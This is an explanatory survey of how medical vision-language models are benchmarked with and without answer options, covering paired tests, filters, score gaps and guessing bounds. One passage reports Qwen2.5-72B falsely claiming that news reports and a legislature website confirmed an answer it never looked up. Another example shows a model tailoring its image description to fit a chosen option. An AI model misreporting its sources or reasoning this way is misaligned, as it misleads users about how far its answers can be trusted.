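# Multiple-choice and open-ended evaluation of medical vision-language models

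## What medical image benchmarks ask and how they score answers

A medical vision-language model takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT slice or a pathology slide, and a question in ordinary language, and answers in text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Many benchmarks give the model a short list of possible answers to choose from. Others give no list, so the model has to write the answer itself. The same model can score very differently in the two formats, and some models' scores drop more than others' without the list.

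A common design has three parts, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-VQA*, describe for their own models. A visual encoder turns the image into a set of numerical vectors, a text encoder does the same for the question, and a decoder combines the two and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

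P(answer | image, question) = p(a₁ | image, question) × p(a₂ | image, question, a₁) × …

This procedure does not require a list of options. Zhang and colleagues adapted the same design to multiple-choice questions by adding four options to the question text and training the model to reply with a letter.

People outside research labs also use benchmark scores. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, point out that people consult multiple-choice leaderboards when they select a language model. Developers use the scores to compare a new model with its rivals. For example, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed2*, report a mean of 73.72% over five medical image benchmarks for their larger model. This was the highest mean among the open-weight models they evaluated (models whose parameters anyone can download) and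 0.22 points behind GPT-5. All five benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a program checks the letter the model picks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, began by asking whether an "AI Pathologist" could pass the American Board of Pathology's examination. They regarded passing it as an important step towards AI-aided clinical decision support. A hospital comparing two products may find that benchmark scores are the only figures both vendors publish.

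### The parts of a question

A multiple-choice question has a stem (the question text), a key (the correct option) and one or more distractors (the wrong options, which should be plausible enough to attract someone who misunderstands the topic). With K options, random guessing gives an average score of 1/K, called the chance level.

Take an invented example. A frontal chest X-ray shows air between the left lung and the chest wall, and the stem reads "What is the main abnormality in this image?" In the multiple-choice or closed format, the model also sees four options:

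- A. Left-sided pleural effusion
- B. Left-sided pneumothorax
- C. Right lower lobe pneumonia
- D. Enlarged heart

The correct answer is B, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the open-ended format, the model gets only the image and the question stem, and a good reply would be "left pneumothorax".

When the model sees the options, it has to compare four descriptions with one picture. It may recognise the pneumothorax immediately, or it may rule out C because the right lung looks clear and D because the heart is of normal size, then choose between the other two. It can also infer from the list that the question is about a single finding, and roughly how much detail the answer needs. Without the list, the model has to notice the faint edge of the collapsed lung without a hint, retrieve the name, and decide whether to mention the side. Deciding whether an answer such as "collapsed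 left lung" or plain "pneumothorax" earns the mark is a separate research problem.

Balepur and colleagues use the term "validation" for picking an answer from a list and "generation" for writing one, and they cite work showing that language models are not consistent across the two. Educators call the open format a constructed-response question, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also draws this parallel.

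Older medical datasets use the word "closed" more loosely. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) uses it for questions with "yes/no and other limited choices", such as whether a mass is on the left or the right. The model isn't given a list of options, but the wording of the question makes the possible answers clear. The word "open" can also mislead. *PathVQA* describes all 32,799 of its questions as open-ended in the abstract, but later classifies 16,334 of them as yes/no.

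A model can sometimes score above chance without any knowledge. About 30% of the correct answers in PMC-VQA's test set are option B, so a model that always answers "B" beats the 25% expected from random guessing.

### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks that recur in this literature mix closed and open questions. VQA-RAD, by Lau and colleagues, contains 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 radiology images. SLAKE, by Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), has 642 radiology images and about 14,000 questions in English and Chinese. Doctors chose these questions from templates or rewrote them. PathVQA, by He and colleagues, has 4,998 pathology images, with questions generated from captions in textbooks and an online library and then checked by hand.

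The four newer benchmarks mainly use multiple-choice questions. For PMC-VQA, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write four-option questions from the captions of figures in research articles, and about 227,000 questions remained after filtering. Hu, Li and colleagues built *OmniMedVQA* by converting 73 medical image classification datasets into questions about imaging method, anatomy, diagnosis and severity. MMMU, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), collects college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in six disciplines, including Health & Medicine. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) wanted *MedXpertQA* to be closer to a doctor's work, so they took questions from licensing and specialty board examinations, often with patient records attached. They discarded any question that one of their basic AI models answered correctly in all four attempts. The part with images is called MedXpertQA-MM.

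| Benchmark | Test questions | Format | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 451 | closed and open | mostly yes/no | about 50% on yes/no |
| SLAKE (English) | 1,061 | closed and open | few, from the wording | about 50% on yes/no |
| PathVQA | 6,719 | half yes/no, half open | yes/no | 50% on yes/no |
| PMC-VQA (hand-checked set) | 2,000 | closed, also run open | 4 | 25% |
| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 | closed | 2 to 4 | 25–50% |
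| MMMU, Health & Medicine | 1,752 | almost all closed | varies | 25.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | closed | 5 | 20% |

The differences in the last column matter when averaging across benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report a mean over the last four rows and the medical part of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU that offers up to ten options, according to *OctoMed* (2025). Random guessing would therefore score about 10% on one component and at least 25% on another. Their larger model scores 59.40% on MedXpertQA-MM and 92.93% on OmniMedVQA, and part of that difference comes from the number of options.

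A benchmark's name is not enough to identify which format a researcher used. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports an evaluation on OmniMedVQA that discards the options and one on VQA-RAD that keeps only the yes/no questions. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) built *MMBU* from 410 biomedical datasets, with a closed version of every task, in which the model selects the answer from a pool of candidates, and an open version, in which it produces the answer directly. *BioLoom* (2026) applies 2,677 MMBU questions to models that cannot generate text. These models only measure how well an image and a piece of text match, so the evaluation attaches each option to the question in turn and counts the best match as the answer. The paper states that this is a closed test and not MMBU's official protocol.

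### Why multiple choice became the default

Multiple choice began as a way to save labour. Balepur and colleagues recount that Frederick Kelly introduced it in 1914 for a reading test in Kansas, the US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and automatic marking later spread it to schools, university admissions and driving tests. Language-model researchers first borrowed questions from human exams and then kept the format. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) attributes this to the ease of automatic grading and the format's resemblance to familiar exams.

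Medical benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions because the people qualified to judge a free-text answer about a scan are expensive. A program can compare option letters for 100,000 replies at almost no cost, and it always gives the same reply the same mark. Hu and colleagues started from datasets that had correct labels but no wrong options, so they had GPT-3.5 invent some "for the convenience of evaluation".

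Scoring is inexact when a model's reply doesn't clearly give an answer. Hu and colleagues found that some models, especially medical ones, did not reply with one of the options, so they counted the option most similar to each reply as the model's answer. They added a second scoring method because they reasoned that a model might know the medicine but handle the format badly. Yue and colleagues use a set of rules to extract the answer from a longer reply. If the rules find no valid answer, the program marks an open question wrong but picks an option at random for a multiple-choice question, so a model can still get about a quarter of the multiple-choice marks without giving a valid answer.

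Most benchmarks also give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) says this rule persists because it is simple, and notes that it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. In its experiments with 31 language models on text-only questions, some other marking rules, such as giving credit for each distractor a model correctly eliminates, changed the models' ranking more than rewording the prompt did.

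Multiple choice is the default format, but it is less realistic than open-ended questioning. Balepur and colleagues report that 71% of the tasks in GPT-4's technical report are multiple choice, while they estimate that only 7.2% of user requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare given answers. These figures are for general chatbots, but a radiologist who asks a colleague about a scan does not normally supply four answers to choose from either.

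### Two early comparisons

The gap between closed and open questions was already present in results on VQA-RAD, the field's first hand-made dataset. In 2018, Lau and colleagues trained two existing question-answering systems on it and graded the answers by hand, giving half marks for partly correct ones. The better system scored 60.6% on closed questions and 25.4% on open ones. They took the gap as a sign that the models were still guessing. The baseline supports this interpretation, since answering "no" to every closed question would have scored 48.9%.

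The 35-point difference can't be attributed to format alone, because the two scores come from different questions. The clinicians tended to write closed questions about whether a finding was present and open questions about where it was. Which format scored higher also varied by question type. The same system scored 65.8% closed and 0% open on questions about whether something is present, but 60.0% closed and 78.6% open on the imaging method, and 41.7% closed and 72.7% open on the plane of the image. Each type contributed few questions, so these percentages are rough. The likely reason the open format did not lower scores on method and plane is that a question such as "In what plane is this image?" has only about three sensible answers, and a trained system hardly needs them listed.

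SLAKE showed a much smaller difference three years later. The baseline system of Liu and colleagues scored 76.13% on closed and 70.34% on open English questions that required only the image. Here, too, the two formats used different questions. The system also chose its answers from those in the training data instead of writing them, and Liu and colleagues had made sure that every test answer appeared there. "Open" scores from that period often measure how well a system selects from a long list of answers that the question doesn't show.

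From the start, PMC-VQA offered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats, which Zhang and colleagues call Choice and Blanking. They trained fifteen variants of their own model, and the format gap (the multiple-choice score minus the open-ended score) ranged from −0.1 to 7.7 points. Variants that encoded the question separately lost at most 4.1 points without options, while variants that fed question and image together into a generative language model lost at least 4.3. The variants therefore ranked differently in the two formats. The one with the best Choice score, 40.3%, scored 33.6% on Blanking, while another scored 37.1% on Choice and 36.8% on Blanking. The uncertainty intervals of these two variants overlap in both formats, so the scores only hint at a reversal.

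Blanking was only partly open-ended, because the scoring still matched each written answer to one of the four options. A language model that never saw the image could score 27.2% this way. The matching could also fail badly. In both formats, GPT-4 received the original figure caption, which contained the relevant information, in place of the image. It scored 89.3% on Choice but 22.0% on Blanking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low Blanking scores of text-only models to long sentences that the scoring could not match to an option. By that explanation, most of GPT-4's 67-point gap comes from the scoring method.

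If system A beats system B when both can see the answer options, the usual results table therefore doesn't show whether A still beats B when both have to write the answer themselves.

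## Asking the same questions with and without options

A tester can measure how a list of options affects a model's score by asking the same questions with and without the list. The VQA-RAD and SLAKE comparisons did not do this. The test needs paired items, which have the same question and image in both formats.

### Running a paired test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the questions before running any model, so that the results can't influence the choice.
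2. Drop or rewrite each question that makes no sense, or has several right answers, without its options.
3. Keep the image, the stem, the model's settings and the room for written reasoning the same. Only the list of options and the instruction on how to reply should change.
4. Run every model on the surviving questions in both formats.
5. Report the format gap with an interval.

Most mistakes happen in step 2. A language model that rewrites a whole question may add a hint or omit a finding. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how a patient's stated sexual orientation or religion affects models' medical answers, uses a prompt that limits this risk. The rewriting model receives the case, the final question and the options, but returns only a new final sentence, so the case description stays the same. The new sentence must stay as close as possible to the original, without hinting at the answer,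 changing the difficulty or introducing new terms. If the original sentence already works without options, the model leaves it unchanged.

People still have to check the converted questions. *Tinted Frames* (2026) converts questions about non-medical images between multiple-choice, yes/no and open form. Going from multiple choice to open form only requires deleting the options. In the other direction, GPT-5.1 writes the new version, and annotators check that the answer is right and that the option marked correct is clearly the best one. For a medical test that removes options, a similar check would show a specialist only the image and the stem, to see whether they reach the reference answer or a different one that is just as defensible.

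The closed score in step 4 also has to come from only the remaining questions. A published multiple-choice score covers the whole benchmark, including the discarded questions, so subtracting an open score from it would give a difference that reflects both the change of format and the change of questions.

For step 5, it helps to count each model's answers in a two-by-two table. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams for the health professions, does this to compare runs with and without the image, and the same layout suits a comparison of formats. Here is an invented result for one model on 400 questions:

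| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 180 | 100 |
| Wrong with options | 20 | 100 |

The model scores 280/400 = 70% with options and 200/400 = 50% without them, so the format gap is 20 points. Only the two cells where the formats disagree affect the gap. If b is the number of questions the model gets right only with options, c the number it gets right only without them, and n the total, then

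gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 25. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of 400 questions would give a wider interval, about 13 to 27. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong results, also depends only on b and c.

Reporting only the gap would hide the 20 questions in the lower left cell, where the list of options made the model's answer worse, perhaps because the model chose a distractor. Such shifts can be large. In the image-removal test of *JMed48k*, several open-weight models got about 20% of questions right only with the image, but also got 7 to 10% right only without it.

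These formulas assume that the questions are independent. But medical benchmarks often ask several questions about one image, or use several images from one patient, and a model that misreads a scan will probably get all the related questions wrong. Researchers can get a safer interval with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random with replacement, keep all of each patient's questions in both formats, and recompute the gap. After repeating this at least a thousand times, they take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

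### Which questions survive without their options

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of SLAKE, built a filter for this purpose in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. It kept 44.1% of the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set and 48.9% of a sample of 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark with up to ten options per question.

The filter has two stages. In the first, simple rules remove questions with paragraph-length answers, and a language model removes those that depend on their options, ask for an opinion or are too vague. In the second, a language model lists all the correct answers that someone could reasonably give from the image and the stem. If any two differ in substance, not just wording, the filter removes the question. Calculation questions pass this stage automatically. When people checked a sample of the decisions, the false-positive and false-negative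 rates were both 2% for MMMU and both 4% for MMLU-Pro.

Liu and colleagues describe four common reasons for failure:

- The stem refers to the options, as in "Which of the following statements is true?"
- The stem is an unfinished sentence, which the options complete.
- The question asks for a judgement with no objective answer.
- Several answers are correct, and the list happens to contain only one of them.

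The last problem, which is easy to miss, is that a medical question can have several correct answers. "Name a cause of this appearance" may have six good answers, and if the answer key lists only one, a model that gives any of the other five is still correct.

This filter would need changes to work for medical tests, because its prompt treats "best" and "most likely" as signs of a subjective question. Clinical exam questions are often about the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and specialists would agree on the answer if the case is well written. The prompt in *Calibrated?* even uses a question about the "most likely pathology" as its example of a good open-ended question. It would make more sense to let such questions through the first stage and rely on the second, with a clinician checking whether the answer is unique.

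Whatever the selection rules, the questions kept for the open-ended version are not a random sample of the benchmark. They tend to have a short, definite answer, such as a name or a number, and few require weighing several statements. The score gap between the two formats therefore applies to that kind of question, not to the whole benchmark.

Rewriting saves some of the questions that simple deletion would lose. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) uses automatic text patterns to sort more than 38,000 exam questions by their wording, and has a rewrite for 68% of them. If a question lists several statements and offers combinations of them as options, the rewritten version requires the model to name the correct statements. If a question includes an option such as "answers C and D are correct", the rewrite deletes that option and marks both C and D as correct. Only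 questions that a reader can answer from the question text alone become fully open-ended.

In ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), Liu and colleagues assign every question to one of four kinds of rewriting.

*Numeric* questions state the unit and answer format in the stem. A question about a refrigeration cycle, for example, now asks for the power "in kilowatts", so the answer is a bare number that a program can check. *Keyword* questions lose their options, and the answer key becomes a list of accepted synonyms, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke". *Open-answer* questions require a phrase or a sentence, which a judge model grades. One item originally asked the model to complete "Goya created this work while" and now asks what professional position he held at the time. *Per-option verification* is for questions that need their options. Each option becomes a statement that the model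 marks true or false.

This last kind isn't open-ended in the sense used here, since the prompt still includes all the options. It makes up 18.2% of the rewritten MMMU and 50.3% of the rewritten EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry problems with images. These items are harder than the originals for reasons that have little to do with recall. Random guessing has a 20% chance of success with five options, but only a 3% chance when each of five statements must be marked true or false. The new format also removes the information that exactly one statement is true. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5 marked more than one statement true in 72% of its wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 86%.

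### What happened to the scores

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on the rewritten questions, on all four benchmarks. The table shows five of these models. MMLU-Pro has no images.

| Model | MMMU, multiple choice | MMMU, rewritten | Gap on MMMU | Gap on EMMA | Gap on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 59.5 | 19.8 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 flash | 69.6 | 57.7 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
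| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5 | 46.5 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 67.7 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.0 | 32.1 | 27.9 | 17.6 | 16.3 |

GPT-5 leads Gemini-2.5 flash by 9.6 points on MMMU with options but by only 1.8 points when the questions are rewritten without them. Qwen3-VL-8B is slightly ahead of the much larger InternVL3-78B with options and 5 points behind it without them. The paper's table gives no confidence intervals. A cautious calculation for 900 questions gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way on GPT-5's drop on MMMU when options are removed. That drop is clearly real, but differences of 3 or 4 points between two models' drops could be due to chance.

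The size of the drop also depends on how the tester converts the questions. When Liu and colleagues simply removed the options from the MMMU questions that had passed the filter, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell 30 points, from 51.6% to 21.4%. When they used the rewritten questions instead, it fell 20 points, from 51.9% to 31.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the drops were 26 and 10 points. The two methods don't use identical sets of questions, which may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the rewritten questions specify what sort of answer to give, including the unit and the format, while bare stems do not. Reports of a format gap should therefore state how the testers produced the open version.

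The same group also ran the experiment in reverse, adding options to open-ended questions. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and VisualSimpleQA, its counterpart with images. GPT-4.1, with human supervision, wrote five plausible wrong answers to go with each correct one. Starting from open-ended questions avoids the problem of questions that don't make sense without their options.

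Scores rose sharply, and by more than guessing can explain. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share A of the questions and picks at random among six options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is

A + (1 − A) × 1/6

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly in open form would reach 50% this way. The models in the experiment, both open-weight and commercial, consistently scored higher than such guessing would predict, with and without images. The options must have helped them more than a one-in-six guess would, for instance by letting them eliminate wrong answers or recognize the right one.

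None of this evidence is specifically medical. Health & Medicine is one of MMMU's six disciplines, but the scores above cover all six together.

### MMBU, the largest medical comparison

MMBU applies the same idea to biomedical images across its 410 datasets. In their main comparison, D'Cunha and colleagues tested 21 models, of which 16 are open-weight and 5 are commercial, on four tasks:

- In ungrounded classification, the model names what the whole image shows.
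- In grounded classification, it names what lies inside a marked region. This counts as two tasks, because some regions come from object-detection datasets and others from segmentation datasets, in which annotators traced exact outlines.
- In object detection, it has to locate a named object with a rectangular box.

In the first three tasks, the answers are labels. A program reads the model's choice in the closed version, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the label in the open version means the same as the reference. For detection, the model chooses from several boxes in the closed version and writes the coordinates itself in the open version. The box it writes counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

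Scores are F1 values, which range from 0 to 1 and are close to accuracy when each question has one answer. The gaps below are the paper's averages over the 21 models. The open column and the closed score for detection are calculated by averaging the individual scores in the paper.

| Task | Closed | Open | Mean gap | Random guessing, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded classification | 0.308 | 0.067 | 0.241 | 0.199 |
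| Grounded classification, segmentation datasets | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.183 |
| Grounded classification, detection datasets | 0.215 | 0.138 | 0.077 | 0.162 |
| Object detection | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.172 |

On the first two tasks, models lose about four fifths of their score when the label pool is removed. The gap for object detection is small because closed scores are already far below random guessing and can hardly fall further, not because models cope well without options. Scores can be below chance because a reply with no valid option counts as wrong. A format gap is therefore hard to interpret without both scores. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the smallest gap on ungrounded classification, 0.084, because its closed score is only 0.109.

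D'Cunha and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a measure of models' visual ability, because it combines differences in the range of possible answers, what the model has to produce, and how the answer is scored. In detection, for example, choosing a box and writing four coordinates are different skills, so a model could locate a tumour correctly and still get the numbers wrong. In open classification, a strict judge marks a model wrong if it gives a broad category when the reference label is a fine-grained cell type, although the options in the closed version would have shown how specific the answer had to be.

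A second experiment in the same paper shows roughly how much these choices matter. It tested eight models on about 25,000 questions, using prompts that asked for structured reasoning and gave fuller background on each image. It also used a different judge model (Claude Sonnet 5) and measured accuracy instead of F1. For Claude Opus 5, which was in both experiments, the gap on grounded classification from segmentation datasets was 0.332 in the main comparison and 0.151 in the second experiment, mostly because its open score rose from 0.086 to 0.345. In object detection, its gap grew from 0.060 to 0.348, as its closed score rose from 0.203 to 0.488 while its open score stayed at 0.14. The paper cautions that the two sets of results are not comparable as measures of ability, since so much changed at once. The mean gap of 0.241 also reflects one particular set-up, so it shouldn't be used as a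 constant to correct other people's scores.

The 95% intervals on the results come from a bootstrap over questions. For example, the gap for Opus 5 on ungrounded classification is 0.351 ± 0.018. The intervals match those obtained by treating the closed and open scores as independent, which ignores that both formats use the same questions. Resampling both formats together would probably narrow the intervals a little. This makes no practical difference for gaps this large, but it could when two models are close.

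### Gaps between different questions

Other medical benchmarks report multiple-choice and open-ended scores side by side without asking the same questions in both formats. The difference between the scores can look like a format gap even if it comes from differences in the questions.

One example is CareQA-Vision, which Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (*Aloe-Vision*, 2026) built from the exams that doctors and nurses in Spain take to enter specialist training. It has 301 questions, 165 multiple-choice and 136 open-ended. The judge models can award half a mark, so every published open-ended score is a multiple of 1/272, which could easily be misread as meaning that there are 272 open-ended questions.

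All 19 models score lower on the open part, by about 22 points on average. GPT-5.2 scores 80.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 74.6% on the open ones, whereas HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, scores 50.3% and 16.9%. Hulu-Med-7B and MiMo-VL-7B-RL tie at 59.4% with options but score 43.4% and 28.3% without them. The material in both parts is similar, because the open questions also began as multiple-choice questions, which Qwen2.5-72B converted and people then checked. But the benchmark counts the two parts as separate questions, and the open ones may be harder or easier. The samples are also small. The uncertainty on GPT-5.2's difference is more than 9 points either way, so its 6-point drop could be chance. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's 33-point drop is too large to be chance, though part of it may reflect the choice of questions.

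The Bones and Joints benchmark is much further from a paired test. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models score above 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely reach 60% on open-ended ones. The scores above 90% come from text-only exam questions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a short clinical note. The open-ended questions ask for a full diagnosis or treatment plan based on a real patient's history, examination findings and scans. The two sets of questions therefore differ in source, subject matter, use of images and amount of reasoning, as well as in format.

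The benchmark also has 203 multiple-choice questions in which the model must diagnose a condition directly from an X-ray, CT or MRI image. The vision-language models scored between 20% and 40% on these, where random guessing would score 20%. That is lower than the best open-ended scores. If format were the main cause of the headline difference, these questions should have been among the easier ones. Much of the difficulty of diagnosis seems to come from the images instead. When text-only models received a radiologist's report in place of the images, one of them, MedGPT, scored 83.3% on open-ended diagnosis, against 96.0% on the multiple-choice questions about clinical notes. The benchmark is useful evidence that models read orthopaedic scans badly, but it can't show how much answer options help.

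*PathOPEN* (2026) presents a pathology dataset with a multiple-choice question, a yes/no question and one or two open-ended questions for each image. Sharing the images removes one source of difference between the formats, but the questions still differ, and so do the units. The multiple-choice result is an accuracy, which averaged 42.4% over six models, while the open-ended result measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but the paper does compare how the models rank in each format.

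### The drop without any images

Accuracy also falls in paired studies of text-only medical questions, so the fall can't be purely a problem of vision. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve language models 2,576 questions from three medical question sets. Average accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without them. Each model lost about 24 to 40 points, and the drop was significant for all twelve by McNemar's test. They left out a fourth benchmark because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the options changes nothing. Including it would have reduced the average drop from 31.3 to 25.4 points.

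The other three sets were not filtered, however, so they still include any questions that ask "which of the following". Given how many questions failed the ReVeL filter, some of the 31 points probably come from questions that can't be answered properly without the options.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) largely avoids this problem because all 1,035 of its cases ask for a diagnosis, which usually makes sense without options. Seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without them, a gap of about 20 points. The gap ranged from 14 points on questions from Indian medical entrance exams to 35 on a set of public dermatology cases. The true gap could be larger, because the grading may have inflated the scores for open answers. The judge model was given the original options and decided which one each answer matched, and two doctors who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches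 it had accepted.

People also do worse without options. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) wrote free-response versions of medical multiple-choice questions and tested three older language models and human participants on them. The models lost 39 points on average and the humans lost 22. A drop of around 20 points therefore does not prove that a model lacks medical knowledge, since humans also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one.

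## How options raise a score

When a model gets a question wrong in open-ended form but right with options, it may have guessed correctly, recognised an answer it could not produce, or ruled out the other options. It may also have checked each option against the image, learned from the list how detailed the answer should be, or favoured the position where the correct option happened to be. Only some of these routes draw on medical knowledge, so the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores doesn't by itself show how far the multiple-choice score overstates the model's ability.

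### Lucky guesses

Guessing is the only cause whose size follows from arithmetic. The calculation from the SimpleQA experiment, which had six options, works for any number K. Liu and colleagues treat the result as the most that guessing can explain:

guessing bound = open + (1 − open) / K

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 51.6% on MMMU with options and 21.4% without them. With four options per question, guessing at random on the 78.6% it missed without options would add about 19.7 points, giving a guessing bound of 41.1%. Its actual score with options is about 10.5 points higher than that, so guessing could account for roughly two thirds of the 30-point gap. This estimate is approximate because the number of options in MMMU varies and it is unclear from the paper's table whether both scores cover the same questions.

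The number of lucky guesses can also vary. On a 400-question test, this model would guess on about 314 questions and get 79 of them right on average, but anything from 64 to 94 would be unremarkable. That variation would move the final score by about 4 points either way, too little to explain the extra 10.5.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* uses the same calculation and calls the closed score minus the guessing bound "exploitation", which it interprets as accuracy that depends on the options instead of on underlying knowledge. That interpretation is too harsh if the model had knowledge of the condition and the options only helped it recall the name.

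### Recognising an answer the model could not produce

Experiments with text-only models show that such reminders work. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examines words that language models can't produce from their definitions. Given four options, the models identified more than half of these words, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. This held when the three distractors were the words with the most similar definitions, and under a separate test that required the model to define the word correctly when shown it. The paper notes that the harder distractors don't rule out inference, so some of the successes may come from comparing the options.

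*GhazalBench* (2026) found a similar gap with Persian poems. All the models it tested were much better at choosing the correct continuation of a verse from several candidates than at writing it. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 could complete almost none of the verses, but they chose the right continuation at a rate well above chance.

In medicine, a model shown a CT slice full of thin-walled cysts might write "emphysema" when given no options but choose "lymphangioleiomyomatosis", a rare lung disease, when that name is listed. The model has linked the image to the disease, but too weakly to produce the name without seeing it listed.

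### Ruling options out

A model can also reach the right answer by ruling out wrong options, without knowing anything about the correct one. If it rules out one of four options, a random guess among the rest is right 33% of the time. If it rules out two, the guess is right 50% of the time.

A model can use the options to correct its first answer. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B when a resolution against a US state governor was introduced, and it answered 18 February 2021. That date was not among the options in the multiple-choice version. The model then chose the correct date, 24 February 2022, and wrote that news reports and the legislature's website confirmed it, although it had not looked anything up. An open-ended question would not have shown that the first answer was wrong.

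*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* tested when this kind of help arises, using 27 language models and 15 text-only benchmarks. When models saw the options only after they had finished reasoning, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their performance without options. When models could reason after seeing the options, the large ones tended to score well above their free-text results. Harder distractors did not reliably reduce this advantage, and for some models they increased it.

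An evaluator can copy the first version by asking the model to reason in writing before it sees the options, then showing the options and allowing only a single letter in reply. This doesn't work well for models that always reason before they reply, because they can start eliminating options as soon as they see them.

### Working backwards from an option to the image

An option also suggests what to look for. A radiologist who reads "pneumothorax" in a list will check the edge of the lung for a fine line, and may find one they missed at first. A model that does the same is using the image properly.

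A model can choose an option first and then describe the image to fit it. Liu and colleagues give an example with a painting. When "egg tempera" was among the options, the model described a matte finish and delicate colours and called them typical of egg tempera. When they replaced that option with "none of the above", the model described the texture and detail of the same painting as typical of oil paint. This is a single example, but it is a reason not to accept a fluent description of an image as evidence that the model used the image.

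Searching for reasons to support each option can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that without options, reasoning models did better on a text-only test about what story characters believe, while the score of the non-reasoning Qwen3-8B fell from 0.557 to 0.510.

### Learning how specific to be

Options also show a model how much detail the answer needs. For example, the options "adenocarcinoma", "squamous cell carcinoma" and "small cell carcinoma" indicate that "lung cancer" is too broad.

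In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had a judge model match free-text answers to text-only medical exam questions with the original options. Up to 10% of answers in each dataset matched no option, and some of these were valid but more or less specific than the options. A second judge decided whether each unmatched answer was medically correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of its decisions and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. In this benchmark, then, differences in specificity can explain only a limited part of a large gap between scores with and without options.

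Answer options may matter more for images, where the same picture can support a broad label or a narrow one. D'Cunha and colleagues compared prompts with and without background such as the specimen type, stain and body part. For GPT-5.4-mini, full background improved the naming of marked regions more clearly in the open-ended version than in the multiple-choice one. One likely reason is that the options already supplied some of that information.

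Results on the rewritten MMMU questions are similar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's guessing bound on them is 48.9%, only 3 points below its closed score of 51.9%. When the options were simply deleted, the gap was 10.5 points. The two sets of questions differ, but some of the apparent skill at using options may have come from vague open questions.

### Habits about option position

Favoring one letter raises a score only if that letter is correct unusually often. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a strong imbalance in the correct letters for 1,227 multiple-choice questions about whole pathology slides. Always choosing the most common correct letter would score 40.7%.

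They then shifted every option by one or more places without changing its wording. Both specialist models they tested, SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA, had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Since the medical content was the same, the original scores must have depended partly on the options' positions.

Position habits, such as repeatedly choosing the same letter, aren't always important. *JMed48k* checked for them in five medical models that scored at or below chance on questions that depend on an image. Any effects were small compared with the gap of more than 30 points between commercial and medical models. An evaluator can easily check for the problem by shuffling the options and reporting the score a model would get by always choosing the most common correct letter.

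### The rescue rate

The format gap has a drawback as a measure of how much options help. A model that already answers 90% of questions in open form can gain at most 10 points from options, while one that answers 20% can gain 80. The rescue rate, g, allows for this by dividing the gap by the share of questions the model failed in open form:

g = (closed − open) / (1 − open)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the options deleted, g is 30.2 / 78.6 = 0.38. Random guessing among four options would give 0.25. On MMBU's whole-image classification task, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.478 with options and 0.128 without them, so g is 0.350 / 0.872 = 0.40. The chance level there is 0.199. The MMBU figure is approximate because the formula is meant for percentages of correct answers and those scores are F1 values.

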